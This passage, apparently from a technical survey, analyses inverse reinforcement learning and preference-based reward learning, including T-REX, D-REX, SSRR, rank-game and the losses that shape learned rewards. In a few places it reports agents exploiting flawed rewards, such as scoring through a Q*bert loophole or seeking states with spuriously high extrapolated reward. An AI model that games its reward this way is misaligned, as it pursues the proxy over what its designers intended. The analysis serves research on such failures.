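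These magnitudes depend on the noise model being right. If a judge prefers one clip 94 percent of the time, the plain Bradley-Terry model implies a reward difference of 2.75. If the judge answers at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same frequency implies a difference of 4.49. Estimating the frequency also requires many repeats of the same comparison, or enough similar ones.

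Comparisons between lotteries show how much better one trajectory is than another, even if the judge makes no mistakes. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, and the judge ranks lotteries by expected return, for example by comparing a certain outcome with an even chance of two others. These rankings determine the reward up to its scale and a form of shaping that shifts all returns equally. The ranking game's inequality also compares distributions, using the average reward under each policy's visitation distribution, but a person who watches one clip from each policy compares only two samples.

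The table summarises what Skalse and colleagues' results imply for unlimited data from one environment. Rewards for transitions that cannot occur always stay open.

| Data | What stays open | Orders all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | How bad each inferior action is | No |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Shaping, and the split of reward among next states | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Scale; in some environments everything but the order and sign of rewards | Not always |
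| Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips of every length | Nothing | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal value in all starting states | Yes |
| Comparisons of lotteries | Scale, and shaping with equal value in all starting states | Yes |

### Preferences that fit no reward

So far at least one informative reward has satisfied the comparisons. No reward can satisfy them if a judge strictly prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because the three differences in average reward would all have to be positive, yet they add up to zero. If the judge's preferences are weak, a reward satisfies the cycle only if it gives all three behaviours the same average.

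Some preferences without cycles also fit no Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories, and proves that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

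Imagine a robot that paints two rooms, visits them equally often and chooses red or blue in each. Its owner wants the rooms to have different colours but does not mind which is which. Since a Markov reward scores each room separately, the returns of the four policies satisfy

J(red, red) + J(blue, blue) = J(red, blue) + J(blue, red)

Both sides contain each room's reward for red and for blue exactly once, so they are equal. The owner wants both policies on the right to beat both on the left, which would make the right side larger. No Markov reward can therefore produce this ranking, although the owner's preference is consistent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a counterexample by Abel and colleagues with the same structure, where the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two states.

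In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, three of four such policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes those three equally optimal makes the fourth optimal too, as the equation above implies. But a reward can rank all three above the fourth if the three don't have to tie. With a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue, the three acceptable policies average 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the fourth, which is all blue, averages 0. A third kind of failure arises when two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. They have the same visitation distribution, so no reward can separate them.

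One remedy for the painting robot is to let the reward depend on what has already happened, such as the colour of the other room. A reward machine does this by keeping a summary of past events, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a policy ordering that reward machines can produce but Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, which states a task as a logical formula about events over time, can also produce that ordering. However, in deterministic environments it can only sort deterministic policies into two classes, so it cannot rank three of them from best to worst without ties.

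Abel and colleagues also gave polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. In principle, a designer with a small, fully described environment could use them to check whether any reward fits a set of preferences before training. Training a neural network on inconsistent preferences doesn't reveal the inconsistency, because it still produces whichever reward has the lowest loss.

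### Demonstrators with a declared shortfall

The comparisons above set a minimum on the gap between two behaviours. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use inequalities that set a maximum. They assume several imperfect demonstrators, each with a visitation distribution d and a declared bound ε on how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator and every achievable behaviour d′,

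r · (d′ − d) ≤ ε

Rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, since otherwise shrinking the reward would satisfy any bound. In the three-state example, suppose the behaviour (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is declared to fall short of the expert by at most 0.12. Its shortfall is 0.6·(R_A − R_B), so R_A can exceed R_B by at most 0.2. This rules out the reward (1, 0, 0), which the ordering R_A ≥ R_B ≥ R_C allowed.

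Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when at least one reward still in the set gives the demonstrator a shortfall larger than the new bound. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both requiring that the declared bounds exclude no correct reward. They measure error by how far the truly optimal behaviour could fall short under a reward that remains feasible.

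If some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour, this error is at most the mixture's distance from optimal behaviour plus its average declared bound. Another guarantee can hold even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. For every badly wrong reward, it requires a demonstrator whose bound is nearly tight under some correct reward, and whom the optimal behaviour outperforms by more under the wrong reward than under that correct one. The wrong reward then violates that demonstrator's bound. A designer who declares loose bounds to be safe therefore weakens this guarantee.

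Kim and colleagues also construct a case in which Bradley-Terry reward learning fails. Of three possible actions, one demonstrator always takes the best, two nearly always take the second-best, and one takes the worst. The judge ranks each of the first three demonstrators above the last but never compares those three with one another. When rewards must sum to one, the fit puts all the reward on the second-best action, because two of the three comparisons favour it. The example shows how uneven data can distort a fit, but the feasible-set method has an advantage here because the zero bound gives it the extra information that the first demonstrator is optimal. If the judge also ranked that demonstrator above the other two, the Bradley-Terry fit would put all the reward on the best action.

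Kim and colleagues ran experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which offer shortcuts to demonstrators who know about them. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy baseline, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When later demonstrators also knew more portals, the shortfall fell to 0.002, compared with 0.330 for the baseline. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking-based method, which they say performed worse than both other methods and needs strict orderings that this setting does not assume.

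They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require five software tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly. The model scored a correct solution above a solution with a single wrong tool name 63.7 percent of the time when trained with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with all five. The baseline averaged 32.3 percent.

These results support the idea that imperfect demonstrators with different skills can jointly identify a good reward, but they do not test how well people can specify the bounds. Every demonstrator in both experiments had the same bound of 0.1, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the bounds when the true values are unknown. The feasible set still contains the constant reward. To choose a reward from this set, their method maximises the gap between the average demonstrator and a policy assumed to be much worse,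 so it also depends on a comparison. If someone can say how much better one demonstrator is than another, that margin also excludes the constant reward, and margins add up along a chain of comparisons.

### What people still have to judge

With pairwise comparisons, nobody has to write a reward that assigns a number to each state. A judge can rank two recordings of a boat race without deciding what a second in the lagoon is worth. But if the agent will later have to trade time in the lagoon against the risk of a crash, some comparison has to include that trade-off. Otherwise, the loss function and the network will determine the relative weights of the two in the learned reward. Someone therefore has to decide which behaviours to compare, including poor ones that no expert would show.

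People also have to decide what the reward can depend on. The painting robot's owner could answer every question correctly and still not get two different colours, because the state doesn't include the other room. The designer also has to specify how reliable the judge is or how large a margin to require, since the size of the learned rewards depends on that choice.

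## Choosing the comparisons

The comparisons in D can come from four sources. The algorithm can assume that the expert beats the current policy, or a person can rank a fixed set of recordings before training starts. A program can also generate new behaviour with a presumed ranking, or a person can answer questions while the agent learns. All four enter the reward player's loss in the same form, but they differ in how much effort they take and how they can be wrong.

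### The expert against the agent

Once a demonstration exists, the expert-agent comparison needs no extra labeling, and the algorithm updates it every round. Sikchi and colleagues gave rank-game a single recording of an expert's states on each of five simulated walking and running tasks. They added interpolated comparisons, described below, but no rankings from a judge. After two million steps, the policies scored between 87 and 101 on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100. The experts were policies trained to convergence on the true reward, so the assumption that the expert was better held for nearly all of training.

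The assumption eventually becomes false if the expert is flawed. The boat racer from the earlier examples averages 0.75, spending 70 percent of the time on the course, 10 percent in the lagoon and 20 percent in the harbour. If the agent learns to skip the harbour and spends 90 percent of its time on the course and 10 percent in the lagoon, it averages 0.95, but the algorithm still ranks it below the expert. Under the supremum loss, with rewards between 0 and 1, the reward player now gives 1 to the harbour and 0 to the course, because the harbour is the only place the expert visits more often than the agent does. The next policy update therefore steers the boat back towards the harbour.

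This keeps the agent near the expert's level, though less strictly in practice than the example suggests. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trained GAIL on deliberately poor demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the best of the poorest demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5 and GAIL's policy covered 7.4. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and GAIL's policy covered 8.1. GAIL's objective doesn't reward improving on the demonstrator, but a policy that matches the demonstrator only roughly can do better or worse.

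### Ranking recordings before training

A learner that aims to outperform its demonstrator needs evidence about which changes in behavior are improvements. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gets this evidence from a ranking of recorded, imperfect demonstrations. It works in four steps.

1. Collect a small set of trajectories and rank them from worst to best. The recordings need only states.
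2. Draw two trajectories at random, cut a snippet of the same length from each, and label the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one.
3. Fit a neural network reward to thousands of these snippet pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Freeze the reward and train a policy on it by reinforcement learning.

Twelve ranked recordings contain only 66 pairs, which is too few to train a network on images. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues cut the recordings into snippets of 50 to 100 observations, which gave about 6,000 training pairs. Some of these pairs are labeled wrongly, because a highly ranked recording can contain a bad stretch. To reduce this problem in the Atari games, they never compared a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one. They also blanked out the score and the number of lives so that the network could not read the score off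 the screen.

On the robots, T-REX often far outperformed its demonstrations. From the nine worst recordings of HalfCheetah, it produced a policy that covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of the nine and 199 for a policy trained on the true reward. On Hopper, T-REX reached 15.1 from recordings that never exceeded 3.7, close to the 15.9 of a policy trained on the true reward. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, it covered only 7.3 with its better set of demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6. The learned reward tracked the true one less closely there. On all three robots, the agent also received a hand-written penalty for using large forces, but the penalty alone did not make the robots walk.

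For the main results, Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by their true returns. They then repeated the Atari experiments with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers saw pairs of videos and a short description of the game's goal. Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair, used the most common answer as the label, and discarded pairs without a clear majority.

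| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 79.6% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 | 80.4% |
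| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | 84.7% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. The share of correct labels doesn't predict where T-REX succeeds. It succeeded on Beam Rider, where only 63 percent of the labels were correct, and failed on Pong, where 80 percent were. In a separate test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated having about 15 percent of pairs in the wrong order. These swaps mainly affect trajectories of similar quality, so we can probably infer little from that figure about a judge who confuses a good trajectory with a terrible one.

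These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance. Each comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, and a designer who lacks the true reward could not choose that way. A high score also does not prove that the learned reward was right. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true returns of new trajectories poorly, but the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, even with the true ranking, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, a maze game in which the player has to blow up walls and rescue people. It also failed to learn from human recordings of two other maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman.

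The frozen reward is another weakness. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for demonstrators of mixed ability, argues that a policy trained on a fixed reward can reach states that appear in no demonstration. The network can only extrapolate the reward for those states, and the agent may seek them out because the extrapolated reward is high.

### Ranking by added noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and many existing recordings are unranked. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which produces a ranking without a judge. D-REX clones the demonstrator's policy, then deliberately makes the clone worse by running it at different noise levels ε. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the cloned policy's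 action otherwise. D-REX ranks every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more, and passes the ranked trajectories to T-REX.

For each robot task, Brown and colleagues started from one demonstration of 1,000 steps. They ran a policy cloned from it five times at each of 20 noise levels, which gave 100 ranked trajectories without human judgements. For Atari they used ten demonstrations and five noise levels. The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise means worse performance. Average performance did fall almost steadily as they raised the noise.

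The learner can use the noise to find which features of behaviour depend on skill. If the boat spends less time on the course as noise increases, then time on the course probably deserves a high reward. A feature that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. But this method can't distinguish consistent mistakes from consistent successes. If the racer stops in the harbour on every lap, noise will disrupt the stops along with everything else, and the learned reward may treat the stops as part of the skill.

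D-REX outperformed the best demonstration on all nine tasks except Pong, by 77 percent on Hopper and 418 percent on HalfCheetah. On Q\*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Without Q\*bert, the average gain across the Atari games was 39 percent. As with T-REX, these results are the best of three runs. Because a noisy player tends to die early, the learned reward might have been just a bonus for staying alive. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a reward of 1 for every time step, and D-REX beat those agents in every game except Pong.

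They also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from optimal return must exceed

ε_Φ + 2·‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

where ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state and ε_Φ measures how far the learned policy's feature totals are from those of an optimal policy. With γ = 0.9 and a reward that is wrong by at most 0.05, the last term is 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 10, so the theorem offers nothing for a demonstrator who already earns more than 9. It is easiest to guarantee an improvement on a poor demonstrator. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, but it explains why the most impressive gains over demonstrations come from the worst demonstrations.

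### How much worse does noise make the agent?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels and ignores their size. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, showed what this does to the learned reward. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃ under the learned reward. The Bradley-Terry loss on all three pairs is lowest, for given r₁ and r₃, when

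r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

whatever the middle noise level was. A trajectory with 1 percent noise gets the same return as one with 50 percent noise, provided that the other two have 0 and 100 percent. The result treats the three returns as free numbers. A real network has to give the same reward to a state wherever it occurs, which limits the effect when trajectories overlap, but the loss still pulls towards the midpoint.

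Chen and colleagues then added noise to well-trained policies on five Atari games and five simulated robots and measured how performance changed. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness depended on the task. A fitted sigmoid explained 99.6 percent of the variation on average, compared with 81.2 percent for the relationship that D-REX's loss implies.

Their method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), estimates this curve without the true reward. It trains an initial policy and reward on the flawed demonstrations by adversarial imitation, runs the policy at many noise levels, and scores the runs with the initial reward. It then fits a sigmoid to these scores, which smooths out errors in the initial reward, and trains a new reward to make each trajectory's return match the curve. Chen and colleagues also add noise to the policy during the adversarial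 stage, so that the initial reward is trained on the kind of clumsy behaviour it later scores.

Returns under SSRR's reward correlated with the true returns at 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant. D-REX reached about 0.85 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Ant. For Hopper, the paper gives D-REX's correlation as 0.797 in one place and −0.023 in another, so that comparison is hard to use. SSRR's policies improved on the demonstrations by 141 to 192 percent on average, and D-REX's by no more than 89 percent on any of the three robots. Brown and colleagues had reported a gain of 418 percent for D-REX on HalfCheetah, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on the demonstrations and on how one counts the runs. In a physical test, a robot arm trained with SSRR hit table-tennis balls with 40 percent more topspin than the person who had demonstrated the stroke.

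SSRR corrects the spacing between noise levels but still uses noise to generate bad behaviour. The same researchers criticised that choice a year later in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021). They point out that a random action matters a great deal in some states and hardly at all in others, so two runs with the same noise can differ widely. Noise also produces only some kinds of failure. In CoastRunners, for example, noisy steering will rarely produce the deliberate circling that earned so many points, so the ranking is unlikely to include it. Their follow-up method degrades trajectories systematically, and they report that its rewards correlate with the true reward at least as well as those of an earlier leading method. *Imitating the Imperfect* suggests that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more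 complex tasks, and proposes inferring each demonstrator's skill from the data instead.

An agent's learning history can also supply a ranking. Brown and colleagues took recordings from an agent in training, assumed that later ones were better, and ran T-REX on that order. On HalfCheetah's poorest recordings, the resulting policy covered a distance of 51.4, slightly more than with the true ranking. On Hopper it covered 10.7, compared with 15.1 with the true ranking. However, the recorded agent improved over time because it was learning from the true reward. The natural use would be to learn from watching a human beginner practise, which the experiment did not test.

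### Ranking by interpolation

Sikchi and colleagues generate comparisons without running any new behaviour. They take two trajectories that D already ranks, such as one from the expert and one from the agent, and average them step by step. Write λ for the share of the better trajectory. (The paper's text and its formula number the endpoints in opposite orders.) The mixture is

τ_λ = (1 − λ)·τ_worse + λ·τ_better

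Here each trajectory is a table with one row per time step and one column per measured quantity, and the algorithm pads short trajectories to equal length. The experiments used five intermediate mixtures, for example with λ = 1/6, 2/6, ..., 5/6. The algorithm ranks all seven trajectories, the five mixtures and the two originals, by λ and assigns them reward targets that rise from 0 for the worst to k for the best.

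If the true reward is linear in the quantities being averaged, this ranking is correct whenever the original comparison is, because the mixture's return is (1 − λ) times the worse return plus λ times the better one, which rises with λ. If the reward isn't linear, the ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose the expert steers a boat five metres to the left of a rock, and a slower agent steers five metres to the right. The halfway mixture hits the rock, yet the algorithm ranks it above the agent's safe route. The ranking fails here because a penalty for hitting the rock isn't linear in the boat's position. One could instead average a feature such as distance from the rock, but someone would have to choose the right features.

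Interpolation makes the reward smoother, so the policy player can optimize it more easily. It adds no information about the task, because each mixture comes from a pair that D had already ranked. When Sikchi and colleagues removed only the mixtures, training became less stable and needed more interaction with the environment. They describe the mixtures as contributing relatively little compared with the loss, the range of the reward and the update schedule.

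### Asking a person during training

Comparisons collected before training cannot cover behaviour that the agent has not yet invented. Christiano and colleagues' system asks for comparisons during training, using clips of what the agent has just done. If the agent discovers a lagoon full of targets, clips from the lagoon can appear among the next questions, and the judge has a chance to mark them down before the behaviour becomes a habit.

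Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 answers would cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. Timing is a bigger problem than money, because someone has to be available whenever the agent's behaviour changes. The reward also changes while the agent is learning from it. Live answers still require a model of the judge. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, warns that fitting Bradley-Terry to a judge whose biases are unknown could lead to poor inferences about what the judge wants.

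Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to this procedure. Their agent first learns from four to seven recorded games that include the player's actions. Training penalises the agent unless it rates the demonstrated action above every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The judge then compares clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, and these preferences are used to refine both the reward and the policy. Because the agent has already learned from demonstrations, the judge can skip the early stage in which every clip shows it acting randomly.

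In an appendix, Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with published results for this system, which used about 3,400 preference labels per game, generated from the games' true scores. The system exceeded its best demonstration in only three of nine games, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the margin holds the agent too close to the demonstrator's choices. But its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than those given to T-REX, which makes them much harder to exceed. In Hero, it counts as a failure because it scored 35,000 against a best demonstration of 99,320, while T-REX scored zero. T-REX had the higher score in three of the seven games that both played (Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest), using 66 comparisons and no questions during training. These results suggest that T-REX needs less labeling, but they do not show that fixed rankings produce better players.

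### Opening a door and turning a pen

The main evidence for mixing sources comes from two simulated manipulation tasks in Sikchi and colleagues' experiments. In one, a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to open a door. In the other, a hand with many joints has to turn a pen to a given orientation. In both, the agent is given only the expert's states and gets little sign of progress until it nearly succeeds, so it has to find the right movements almost by luck.

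None of the earlier observation-only methods solved either task, even with more expert data. Rank-game with interpolated comparisons also failed. In videos of policies trained without an offline ranking, the hand keeps dropping the pen and the gripper does not get the door open. Sikchi and colleagues then added ten ranked trajectories of mixed quality and ranked the expert above all of them. In the loss, the expert-agent comparison had a weight of 0.7 and the offline ranking 0.3. Rank-game then came close to the expert on both tasks. T-REX, which learned only from offline rankings, failed on both with 10, 20 and 50 preferences drawn in the same way.

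Neither source was enough alone in these tests. Comparing rank-game with and without the ten trajectories is more informative than comparing it with T-REX, because T-REX also uses a different loss and never updates its reward. With only these ten trajectories added, rank-game solved tasks that had remained unsolved even with additional expert trajectories.

In these experiments, however, the researchers computed the ranking from the written reward that the method is supposed to make unnecessary, rather than asking people to rank the trajectories. The ten trajectories came from the stored experience of an agent trained on that reward until it had mastered the task, so a uniform sample can include attempts where the gripper already turns the handle. Someone without a written reward would have no such store and would have to produce useful partial attempts another way, perhaps by operating the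 robot by hand. Ranking ten attempts takes at most 45 comparisons, so recording them would probably take more work than ranking them. A human ranking would also contain errors, as the Mechanical Turk labels did.

### What 60 percent noise means

Sikchi and colleagues tested errors in the offline preferences, but only on the door task. They report that rank-game still reached near-expert performance with at least 60 percent noise. They describe the noise as flipping a given percentage of trajectory snippets at random, which could mean two very different things.

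If "flipping" means reversing a label, only 40 percent of the comparisons are correct at 60 percent noise. If the same states recur across many comparisons, their rewards under rank-game's loss settle near the average of the targets k and 0, which is 0.4k for truly better snippets and 0.6k for truly worse ones. The robot would then learn from a reward that rates bad attempts above good ones.

If the researchers instead replaced 60 percent of the labels with coin tosses, half of the replaced labels would be right by chance, so 70 percent of all comparisons would remain correct. The average targets would be 0.7k and 0.3k, which preserves the true order with a smaller gap, and the result would be respectable but unsurprising. Sikchi and colleagues liken their set-up to the noise test in the T-REX paper, but that test measured the share of wrong pairs after random swaps between neighbours. Such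 swaps lead at worst to a random order, where about half of the pairs are wrong, so 60 percent does not fit that procedure well either.

If they did reverse the labels, the result undermines the usual explanation of why the ten trajectories help. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the method tolerates noise because the preferences only shape the reward and leave the expert's behaviour optimal. That would explain why bad labels do no lasting harm, but not why the robot needed the offline data to open the door. With most labels reversed, the order of the attempts could hardly have helped. The recordings may have helped just by containing states near the handle. Even under random labels, those states would settle at a reward of about k/2, while the expert-agent comparison pulls the agent's usual states towards 0. The agent would then be rewarded for approaching the handle, whichever attempt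 ranked higher.

One could test this by giving rank-game the same ten trajectories in random order, or with a target of k/2 for all of them. If the robot still opened the door, a designer could collect partial attempts without ranking them.

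## Choosing the loss for the reward player

Many rewards satisfy any given set of comparisons, and the loss determines which of them the policy player maximises. The three-state example shows how much the chosen reward can vary with the loss. The expert divides its time between states A, B and C as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the agent as (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The only comparison ranks the expert above the agent.

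### Four losses and one comparison

Under the supremum loss, the reward player maximises the gap between the expert's average reward and the agent's, here 0.6·(R_A − R_C). With rewards between 0 and 10, the best reward is 10 in A and 0 in C, while B can have any value because the expert and agent visit it equally often. These optimal rewards would be the same if the expert and agent differed in only 1 percent of their time. If the agent then spent slightly more time in A than the expert, the optimal reward in A would jump from 10 to 0.

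GAIL's logistic loss produces a graded reward. At the optimum, its classifier's output D is 0.125 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.875 in C, so the reward, −log D, is 2.08, 0.69 and 0.13. But the reward has no upper limit. If the agent spent only 0.1 percent of its time in A, the reward there would be 6.55, and it would keep rising as the visits became rarer.

Other adversarial methods use different formulas to convert the same classifier's output into a reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) write these rewards as functions of the log ratio ℓ = ln(ρᴱ/ρ^π), which is 1.95 in A, 0 in B and −1.95 in C. GAIL's reward is ln(1 + e^ℓ), while two other methods, AIRL and FAIRL, use ℓ and −ℓ·e^ℓ respectively. FAIRL's reward is −13.6 in A, 0 in B and 0.28 in C, so it penalizes the agent for entering A, where the expert spends most of its time.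 None of these formulas is bounded on both sides. FAIRL did poorly in both of Chirra and colleagues' benchmark suites, probably because its penalty grows exponentially.

The Bradley-Terry loss compares total rewards over trajectories. If the expert visits A, B and C 7, 2 and 1 times in a ten-step trajectory, and the agent visits them 1, 2 and 7 times, the returns differ by 6·(R_A − R_C). The loss is then 0.049 when R_A exceeds R_C by 0.5, and 0.0025 when it exceeds it by 1. Because the loss never reaches zero, training on consistent preferences keeps pushing the two rewards apart until something else, such as a penalty on large outputs, stops it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training with human preferences, accordingly writes the model with unbounded scores.

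Sikchi and colleagues' regression ranking loss is

L_k(D; R) = average over comparisons of ( E_worse[R²] + E_better[(R − k)²] )

Here E_worse and E_better are averages over the states that the worse and better behaviours visit. A reward above k adds to the loss even in the state the expert visits most, so the reward that minimises the loss stays between 0 and k.

| Loss | Reward in A, B and C | Bounded? | Comparisons among poor behaviours |
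|---|---|---|---|
| Supremum, limited to 0–10 | 10, anything, 0 | Only by the imposed limits | Exaggerates the better one |
| GAIL's logistic loss | 2.08, 0.69, 0.13 | No upper limit | Unused, though the classifier could learn from them |
| Bradley-Terry | R_A − R_C grows without end | No | Yes |
| L_k with k = 10 | 8.75, 5, 1.25 | Between 0 and k | Yes |

### The reward that minimises L_k

The numbers in the last row follow from a short calculation. In a single state, the expert-agent comparison contributes

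ρᴱ·(R − k)² + ρ^π·R²

to the loss. Its derivative with respect to R is 2ρᴱ·(R − k) + 2ρ^π·R. Setting this to zero gives

R* = k·ρᴱ / (ρᴱ + ρ^π)

The reward in a state is therefore k times the expert's share of all visits to it. In state A, the expert accounts for 0.7 of the total of 0.8, so the reward is 8.75.

Sikchi and colleagues say L_k is meant to produce a performance gap of k. In this example, the expert's average reward is 0.7·8.75 + 0.2·5 + 0.1·1.25 = 7.25 and the agent's is 2.75, so the gap is only 4.5, although k is 10. The gap equals k only if the expert and the agent never visit the same state. When the agent matches the expert, the reward is 5 in every state they visit, so it no longer shows which of these states are good.

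The gap has a useful closed form. It equals the sum over states of (ρᴱ − ρ^π)·k·ρᴱ/(ρᴱ + ρ^π). Now write ρᴱ in the numerator as half of (ρᴱ + ρ^π) plus half of (ρᴱ − ρ^π). The first half contributes nothing, because both distributions sum to one and their differences cancel. What remains is

gap = k · ½ · Σ (ρᴱ − ρ^π)² / (ρᴱ + ρ^π)

The factor after k is a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Here it is ½·(0.36/0.8 + 0 + 0.36/0.8) = 0.45, and multiplying by k gives 4.5 again.

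Because the differences are squared, the signal fades quickly as the agent improves. Suppose the expert's distribution is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and the agent's is (0.33, 0.33, 0.34). The supremum loss with limits of 0 and 10 still assigns 10 to A and 0 to C, and the gap is 0.1. Under L_k the rewards are 5.07, 5 and 4.93, with a gap of 0.0015. The reward therefore levels out near the expert instead of flipping back and forth, but the policy player also gets a weaker signal for the last corrections.

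### Least-squares GANs, SQIL and the supremum loss

Mao, Li and colleagues (2016) had already used the same regression for image generation in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a discriminator to output a number b for real images and a for generated ones. The optimal discriminator is (b·p_real + a·p_generated)/(p_real + p_generated), which becomes R* when b is k and a is 0. They chose squared error because the logistic loss provides almost no gradient for generated images that the discriminator already classifies as real but that still look wrong.

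That argument doesn't carry over directly to the ranking game, because an image generator learns by differentiating through the discriminator, whereas the policy player uses only the values of the reward. The squared loss does still stop the outputs at their targets. If a network can perfectly separate the expert's states from the agent's, the logistic loss keeps pushing their scores apart, while the squared loss is lowest when the scores are exactly k for the expert's states and 0 for the agent's.

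Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) omits the reward player. It gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every agent transition a reward of 0. If a transition appears in both datasets, the agent's value function, which estimates future return, averages the two labels. With equal amounts of expert and agent data, the average is R* with k = 1. Sikchi and colleagues call SQIL a special case of their loss, with fixed instead of learned rewards.

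L_k is also closer to the supremum loss than their classification suggests. Write r for R − k/2, the reward measured from the middle of its range. Expanding the squares shows that minimising L_k on the expert-agent comparison is the same as maximising

E_ρᴱ[r] − E_ρ^π[r] − (1/k)·( E_ρᴱ[r²] + E_ρ^π[r²] )

The first two terms are the gap that the supremum loss maximises, and the rest penalises rewards far from the middle. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) derived the same equivalence in the opposite direction, starting from an adversarial objective with a squared penalty and arriving at regression towards two fixed targets. So for this one comparison, L_k is a penalised supremum loss, like GAIL's. The penalty keeps the reward bounded and graded, and raising k weakens the penalty.

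Sikchi and colleagues tested L_k against the supremum loss, using the same batch sizes, reward clipping and update schedules for both. L_k learned faster, and with one of the two schedules it reached 99 percent of expert performance on the four-legged Ant, compared with 82 percent for the supremum loss. But the L_k runs also used interpolated comparisons, so the loss alone may not explain the difference. The supremum loss was bounded only by clipping, so the test also doesn't show that L_k beats every adversarial objective with a good penalty.

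The shift by k/2 is harmless in tasks that never end, because it adds the same amount to every return, but it matters if an episode can end early. Rewards between 0 and 10 make staying alive worthwhile for a walking robot, however badly it walks. The same rewards shifted to run from −5 to 5 would give the agent −3.75 per step in state C, so it might get a higher return by falling over. Chirra and colleagues suspect this effect in simplified Atari games, where AIRL's mostly negative rewards appear to have encouraged agents to end the game. Sikchi and colleagues avoid the problem by extending every trajectory that ends early to full length with a special end state, whose reward the reward player learns like any other.

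### Is the reward the right shape?

Sikchi and colleagues say that a policy update under R* amounts to reducing the divergence above. This is only approximately right, because R* itself changes when the policy does. Differentiating the divergence shows that the most direct way for the policy player to reduce it is to maximise a reward proportional to the square of R*. The squared reward gives much less reward to mediocre states. Scaled to a maximum of 10, it is 7.66, 2.5 and 0.16 in the three states, compared with 8.75, 5 and 1.25 for R*. Both versions rank the states in the same order and become flat when the agent matches the expert, so they lead to the same end point.

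Al-Hafez and colleagues noticed that an earlier method, IQ-Learn, also leaves the squared penalty out of the policy's update. The penalty includes an average over the policy's own states, so it should affect that update as well as the reward's. They train an additional network to account for this effect, which rank-game doesn't do.

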